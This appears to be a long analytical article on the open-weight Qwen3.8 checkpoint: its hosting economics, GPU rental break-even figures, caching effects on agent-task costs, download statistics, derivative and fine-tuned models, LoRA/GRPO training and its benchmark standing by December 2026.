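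The calculation assumes a constant load and no cached input. With 81% of input cached, as at OpenRouter's busiest host, the same request would bring in only 1.1 cents, but the GPUs would have much less to do. If the work of processing prompts falls in proportion to the amount of new text, two or three GPUs could replace the 12 that LMSYS used for it, and earnings per GPU would be about $42 an hour. The cache discount therefore costs a host little, as long as it has enough memory for the cache and other uses for the spare GPUs.

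The figures also help explain why hosts don't offer much higher speeds. LMSYS's fastest set-up with separate machines gave each user 334 tokens per second but processed only 108 tokens per second per GPU, which again earns about $1 an hour at Alibaba's prices. If a GPU cost $10 an hour, the host would have to charge more than ten times those prices to break even.

### When renting GPUs pays

A GPU has to process about 114 tokens per second, around the clock, for every dollar of its hourly rent. Rents vary with the provider and the length of the contract. In June 2026 Fireworks charged $6 an hour for an H100, according to xpay, which tracks prices for AI services. The open checkpoint runs best on the newer B300 or GB300, which is likely to cost more from the same supplier. The table uses $6 as a low figure and two higher rents as assumptions:

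| Rent per GPU-hour | Tokens per second needed per GPU | Share of the time at full load, at 2,170 tokens per second | Share of the time at full load, at 5,126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 682 | 31% | 13% |
| $10 | 1,136 | 52% | 22% |
| $15 | 1,705 | 79% | 33% |

A company that rents eight GPUs at $10 an hour each pays $13,440 a week. If its staff use them for 40 hours a week, or 24% of the time, it saves about $6,100 a week in API charges, even with 128 requests running throughout those hours. To break even, it would have to run the GPUs at the same load for another 48 hours a week, for example by processing a backlog of documents at night. But Alibaba charges half price for that kind of batch work, so each extra hour would save half as much. The company would then need about 96 extra hours, or three-quarters of its nights and weekends.

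At 5,126 tokens per second, 40 busy hours a week would just about cover the same rent. But reaching that speed requires 20 GPUs with about 300 requests in progress, and an engineering team that can balance prefill and decode.

Running the model on older chips is also expensive. The 64 H100s that Hyperstack used for the FP8 version would cost $384 an hour at Fireworks' price. The same money buys about 17,000 requests of this length from Alibaba's API, or nearly five per second for that hour.

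Amazon's test gives a less favourable result than vLLM's. With 32 simultaneous requests, each with 1,024 input and 1,024 output tokens, the response times in the Amazon guide imply earnings of about $6 per GPU-hour, or just under $7 with its fastest settings. More simultaneous requests would raise earnings, but at the load Amazon tested, a customer paying $10 per GPU-hour would have paid less using an API. The guide correctly says that running the model yourself means "no per-token API fees at scale", but the customer pays for every hour instead.

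None of this includes staff, spare machines or a share of revenue for Alibaba. A large host can spread those costs over many customers in different time zones, whose busy hours only partly overlap. It can also move GPUs to other models when demand for this one drops. A company running the model only for itself has neither advantage, so an API will be cheaper for most such companies.

A busy host, on the other hand, should be able to charge less than $2 and $6. At 5,126 tokens per second and a rent of $10, it could halve its prices and still earn more than twice the rent. The published figures don't show why hosts haven't done so. Their GPUs may be running well below full load, they may pay Alibaba a substantial share, or they may see no need to compete on price.

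### Why cheap tokens can make an expensive task

Artificial Analysis measured what each model cost per task on its Intelligence Index in August, using the hosted Qwen3.8-Max:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60 | $0.86 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | $1.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57 | $2.03 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 57 | $0.40 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 47 | $0.54 |

Qwen3.8-Max cost 31% more per task than Kimi K3 because it used many more tokens. Moonshot charges one and a half times as much for Kimi K3's input tokens and two and a half times as much for its output tokens. Qwen3.8-Max also cost twice as much per task as Qwen3.7-Max, although the price of each token fell by at least 20%. At Qwen3.7-Max's prices, the tokens Qwen3.8-Max used would have cost at least $1.41 per task.

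Reasoning adds to the cost because users pay for it at the output price. Summarising a 10,000-token contract in 2,000 tokens costs 3.2 cents without reasoning, but 9.2 cents if the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning. The same number of tokens from Kimi K3 would cost 21 cents, though K3 would be slightly cheaper, at 9 cents, if it needed only 4,000 output tokens, including reasoning. Users can reduce the cost by choosing a lower reasoning effort.

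The other cause is the number of steps. When these rose from 14 to 64 per task on GDPval-AA, input tokens rose 15-fold, The Decoder reports. The increase is so much larger because the test resends the whole conversation at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text, the model reads one unit at the first step, two at the second and so on:

- 14 steps: 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105 units
- 64 steps: 1 + 2 + … + 64 = 2,080 units

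This simple model predicts a 20-fold increase, not far from the actual figure.

Caching makes long agent jobs affordable. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and rereads all the earlier ones, a 64-step job reads 2.08 million input tokens, which cost $4.16 without a cache. If the host reuses everything it has already processed, only 64,000 tokens count as new and the input costs 63 cents. At the average prices that OpenRouter's customers paid on 26 November, the same input would cost between 79 cents and $2.29, depending on the host. A poor cache can therefore add far more to the cost of a long agent job than a 10% discount on the list price would save.

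Long reasoning also takes time. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed an average of 47.2 minutes per task for the September snapshot. An operator with its own GPUs pays for that time by the hour, so leaving the API doesn't avoid the cost of long reasoning.

### Reasons to run it anyway

A hospital or law firm may not be allowed to send its documents to an outside company. The Amazon guide lists control over data first among the benefits of open weights, though data on Amazon's servers is still in a cloud company's data centre. For many businesses, a host that promises to keep no customer data is enough, but they have to trust that promise. Location can also be a problem. In late November, OpenRouter could not keep requests for this model within the European Union.

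A company that wants to fine-tune the model on its own examples also has to find the hardware itself, at least for the training, because Fireworks and SiliconFlow both list fine-tuning as unsupported for their versions. It can then run the fine-tuned model on its own GPUs or look for a host that will run it on dedicated ones. DeepInfra offers private endpoints and Fireworks rents out dedicated GPUs, but the customer may still pay for idle time.

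Anyone who has downloaded the weights can also keep using the model if hosting companies withdraw it. Hosts came and went on OpenRouter within a few days in November. By early December, Artificial Analysis had marked even the September snapshot of Qwen3.8-Max as deprecated and was recommending Qwen4-Max, whose weights are closed. A bank that has spent months testing its software with the open checkpoint can keep using that exact model as long as it has machines to run it.

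Those machines are hard to get. Amazon doesn't rent out its eight-GPU B300 servers on demand. Customers have to reserve them through a Flexible Training Plan, for a fixed period and in a particular data-centre zone. This guarantees the hardware, but the customer pays for it even when it's idle. Amazon's software can add or remove copies of the model as demand changes, but removing a copy saves no money if the customer has already reserved the server.

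Even a company with only a few users needs at least one whole server, running a 4-bit copy of the model. If the service must keep running when a server fails, the company needs a second server, which doubles the cost of the smallest set-up and halves the load on each machine.

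## Use by developers: downloads, derivatives and further training

Few developers have the hardware for the open checkpoint, so it has been downloaded far less than the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. A week after Alibaba released the smaller model, Unsloth's copy of it had 5.8 million downloads, about 320 times as many as Unsloth's copy of the open checkpoint. Several companies have published compressed copies of the open checkpoint, but nobody appears to have published a fine-tuned version. By December 2026, newer open models had overtaken the open checkpoint.

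### Download counts

Hugging Face shows a model's downloads over the previous 30 days. An early saved copy of Qwen's page for the BF16 version showed 978, and one from 14 August, two days after the release, showed 3,832. The table gives the latest dated figures for that version and several copies of the model, including NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026), Red Hat AI's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* and dudeman2512's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-FP8*. The two Unsloth figures come from Unsloth's list of its Qwen3.8 models.

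| Model and publisher | Date | Downloads | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkpoint, BF16, Qwen | 14 August | 3,832 | – |
| Open checkpoint, 4-bit, Red Hat | 18 August | 53 | – |
| Open checkpoint, mixed 4-bit and 8-bit, Red Hat | 20 August | 5 | – |
| Open checkpoint, GGUF, Unsloth | 21 August | 18,100 | 106 |
| Open checkpoint, 4-bit, NVIDIA | 30 August | 381 | – |
| Open checkpoint, FP8, dudeman2512 | 3 September | 137 | – |
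| Qwen3.8-27B, GGUF, Unsloth | 21 August | 5.8 million | 2,480 |

No dated count is available for Qwen's own FP8 version, which most operators of large servers would prefer to BF16.

For most models, Hugging Face counts a download whenever someone requests one small file, usually the configuration file, which software reads before it loads the weights. A program that checks this file every time it starts can add to the count without downloading anything else. If all 3,832 downloads of the BF16 version had been complete, Hugging Face would have sent out almost 19 petabytes in about two days. Many of them probably came from people or programs that read only the configuration file.

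For GGUF models, Hugging Face counts each file download separately. Publishers usually split very large models into several files, so one person who downloads Unsloth's 397 GB copy in 50 GB pieces adds eight to the count. This may be one reason Unsloth's copy has more downloads than the original. The gap between the two Unsloth models is smaller when measured in likes, at 23 to one. Each account can like a model only once, but people can like models they cannot run.

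Download counts exclude most use through hosts, because a host can download the files once and serve thousands of customers. The counts also exclude downloads from ModelScope.

### Use through hosts

Coding agents account for much of the open checkpoint's traffic on OpenRouter. In October, OpenRouter listed the five public apps that used the model most. Together they had processed 61 billion tokens with it, over a period that OpenRouter's page doesn't specify. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, accounted for 48 billion of these, and OpenAI's Codex came second with 5.8 billion.

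That is very little by OpenRouter's standards. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) had no Qwen model in the weekly top ten on 9 September, when the tenth-placed model processed 3.27 trillion tokens. The top ten again had no Qwen model in mid-November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, was ninth with 3.92 trillion. All Qwen models together received 5.7% of requests in the first full week of November. The rankings leave out traffic sent directly to Alibaba's API or to private servers, so they don't measure the model's total use.

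OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, reported 125,000 users of the hosted Qwen3.8-Max by 4 September, but only about 96,000 completed sessions. If both figures cover the same period, at least 29,000 of those users completed no session. The model ranked 26th, with 0.1% of OpenCode's tokens. Kimi K3 had more than twice as many recent tokens, and Alibaba's cheaper Qwen3.7-Plus had three times as many.

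Developers who switch from Alibaba to another host of the open checkpoint don't seem to lose quality. OpenRouter ran the same two tests through several hosts and published the results in October:

| Host | GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | TAU-Bench: simulated customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Venice | 92.6% | 74.2% |
| DeepInfra | 86.8% | 78.0% |
| SiliconFlow | 86.4% | 76.3% |
| Alibaba | 86.3% | 76.8% |

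DeepInfra, which was selling a 4-bit copy in September, scored slightly higher than Alibaba on both tests. Venice's lead in science is harder to explain and may come from different settings, such as a higher limit on reasoning. These results are for the open checkpoint on Alibaba's servers, so they don't show whether the download is as good as Qwen3.8-Max.

No organisation appears to have announced that it runs the open checkpoint, apart from hosting providers and companies that make chips or inference software. Hugging Face offers the model through its chat service, HuggingChat. A bank or hospital that runs the model privately has little reason to announce it, so there may be more private use than is publicly known.

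### Copies, draft models and fine-tunes

The known derivatives of the open checkpoint are mostly compressed copies, whose makers changed how the weights are stored but did not train the model further. A large number of derivatives therefore doesn't necessarily mean that developers are building much on a model. Rab007, a Hugging Face user, uploaded the model again with Qwen's description. Red Hat's pruned copy has fewer experts but no extra training.

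RadixArk's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-DSpark* describes DSpark, a new draft model the company trained to predict what the open checkpoint would write. DSpark has 3.3 billion parameters, about 0.14% as many as the checkpoint, and drafts seven tokens at a time. To train it, RadixArk ran the checkpoint, recorded the numbers passing between its layers, and taught DSpark to predict the checkpoint's output from them. DSpark can't answer questions by itself because it relies on those numbers and on the checkpoint's vocabulary tables.

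DSpark helps more with some kinds of text than others. The model averaged 5.30 tokens per pass on the programming test HumanEval, 4.89 on GSM8K and 3.05 on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. If every pass takes the same time, the model writes code 74% faster than it answers the general instructions. RadixArk ran these tests with less randomness in the choice of tokens than Qwen recommends. Less randomness makes the text easier to predict, so users who follow Qwen's recommendation may gain less.

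Fine-tunes of the 27-billion-parameter model, by contrast, appeared quickly. DavidAU, who publishes modified models on Hugging Face, worked with two other groups on a version that typically shortens the model's reasoning by about two-thirds. DavidAU reports more than three million downloads for an earlier fine-tune of Qwen3.6-27B. Hobbyists can fine-tune models of that size, but fine-tuning the Qwen3.8-Max weights takes a rack of servers.

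### What further training takes

The most thorough way to fine-tune a model is to adjust all of its weights. With Adam, the usual training method, this takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weights, the corrections to them and running averages of past corrections. For 2.4 trillion parameters, that is 38 TB, which requires at least 134 GB300s, not counting memory for the training text.

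LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs far less because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions called adapters. A layer normally multiplies its input *x* by a grid of weights *W*. LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, *B* and *A*:

output = Wx + BAx

A grid *W* of 8,192 by 8,192 weights has 67 million numbers. With a rank of 32, *A* has 32 rows of 8,192 numbers and *B* has 8,192 rows of 32, which makes 524,288 numbers in total, 128 times fewer than *W*. *BA* can change the layer's output in only 32 independent directions, but that is often enough to teach a model a style or a narrow skill.

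LMSYS demonstrated adapter training on the open checkpoint with Miles, a training program from SGLang's developers. The adapters had rank 32 and were only on the attention layers. The model's dimensions imply between 50 and 220 million trainable parameters, depending on whether the GDN layers also had adapters. That is less than 0.01% of the model, and the adapters would take up less than half a gigabyte.

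The training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and the tasks were the school maths problems of GSM8K. One round works like this:

1. The inference engine writes several answers to the same problem. Suppose it writes eight.
2. A program checks the final number in each answer and gives 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The trainer compares each answer with the group's average. If six are right, the average is 0.75, so the right answers are 0.25 above it and the wrong ones 0.75 below.
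4. The trainer adjusts the adapters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, and the engine uses the new adapters in the next round.

Even with LoRA, the run used 64 GB300 GPUs, because both the trainer and the engine need the whole model in memory. At an assumed rent of $10 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $15,400 a day.

The model's rewards and test score rose steadily. LMSYS also measured the gap between the token probabilities computed by the trainer, which worked in BF16, and those computed by the engine, which used 4-bit weights. If that gap grows, the model is trained on answers that the trainer's version would have been unlikely to write. The gap stayed flat, which is good evidence that people can train the model this way without running the engine at full precision.

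The run is much weaker evidence that further training makes the model more useful. In AMD's tests, the FP8 version already solved about 96% of GSM8K problems, which left little room for improvement. When all eight answers to a problem are right, there are no better or worse answers to compare. Some of the gain may have come from learning to present answers in the expected format. LMSYS doesn't report how long the run lasted or whether it affected other skills. A company that wants better contract summaries would also need a reliable way to grade them, which is much harder than checking a number.

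NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel is a simpler option that trains the model to imitate example answers. It works directly on the Hugging Face files and supports LoRA and full fine-tuning. NVIDIA's announcement gives no hardware requirements or results for either method.

### Praise and complaints

Developers on Hugging Face were enthusiastic about the release, then joked about running the model on a GTX 1060, a 2016 gaming card with 6 GB of memory. One suggested compressing it to "0.00000001 bit". The model would fit in that memory at 0.02 bits per parameter.

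The release also got 695 points on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, where Philpax posted it as *Qwen3.8-2.4T*. Commenters praised the benchmark scores and the fact that anyone could download a model of this class. Several were more interested in the 27-billion-parameter model due two days later, because they could run it at home. One commenter was excited that the 1-bit copy might match Claude Opus 4.5 on a machine an ordinary person could buy, but others replied that judging a 1-bit copy by the full model's scores was misleading.

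The most common complaint was about missing features. One developer saw no advantage over Kimi K3, "especially with the intentional capability loss". That criticism is fair for vision. Commenters also missed the million-token context, but this complaint is less fair because operators can switch it on. Another commenter pointed out that Alibaba had released only BF16 and FP8 files, while Moonshot had trained K3 to work at 4 bits. But vLLM announced Inferact's 4-bit copies on the same day.

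Some developers doubted the scores. One said the link between Qwen's benchmark results and real-world performance had been "iffy in the past". Another reported that both Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3 did worse than the older GLM-5.2 in tests of software maintenance.

In a security test also reported in the Hacker News thread, Qwen3.8 and Claude Opus 5 each found 81.3% of a set of real software vulnerabilities, and a new DeepSeek model found 87.5%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 16 vulnerabilities, so the gap may be a single one. The open checkpoint scored lower in later tests by Artificial Analysis, with 28.3% on CWE-Bench-AA, 9.5% on DeepsecBench-AA and zero on CyberGym-E2E-AA, according to OpenRouter. The model may be good at spotting flaws in code but poor at longer security tasks, although refusals could also have lowered its scores.

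### Standing in December 2026

*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reported that the hosted Qwen3.8-Max ranked second among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in August. By late November it was no longer near the top. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* put Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 first, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3.

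Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. Amazon (2026) compared it with Kimi K3.1 Pro and several other open models but left Qwen3.8 out of its main coding and agent charts. OpenRouter's page has a score for the open checkpoint on one of the same tests, AutomationBench-AA, which measures how well models work as agents:

| Model | AutomationBench-AA |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 73.3 |
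| Ergo | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 62.2 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 57.8 |
| Open checkpoint | 57.2 |
| Muse Spark Open | 49.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 45.6 |

The open checkpoint is well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models Qwen compared it with in August, but 13 points behind Ergo and 16 behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The gap in coding is probably larger. Qwen reported a score of 56.6 on DeepSWE 1.1 in August, while Amazon's DeepSWE chart shows Kimi K3.1 Pro at 77.9 and Ergo at 74.2. The two companies may have run the test differently, but their scores for Claude Opus 4.8 are close (59.0 and 60.1), so most of the difference is probably real.
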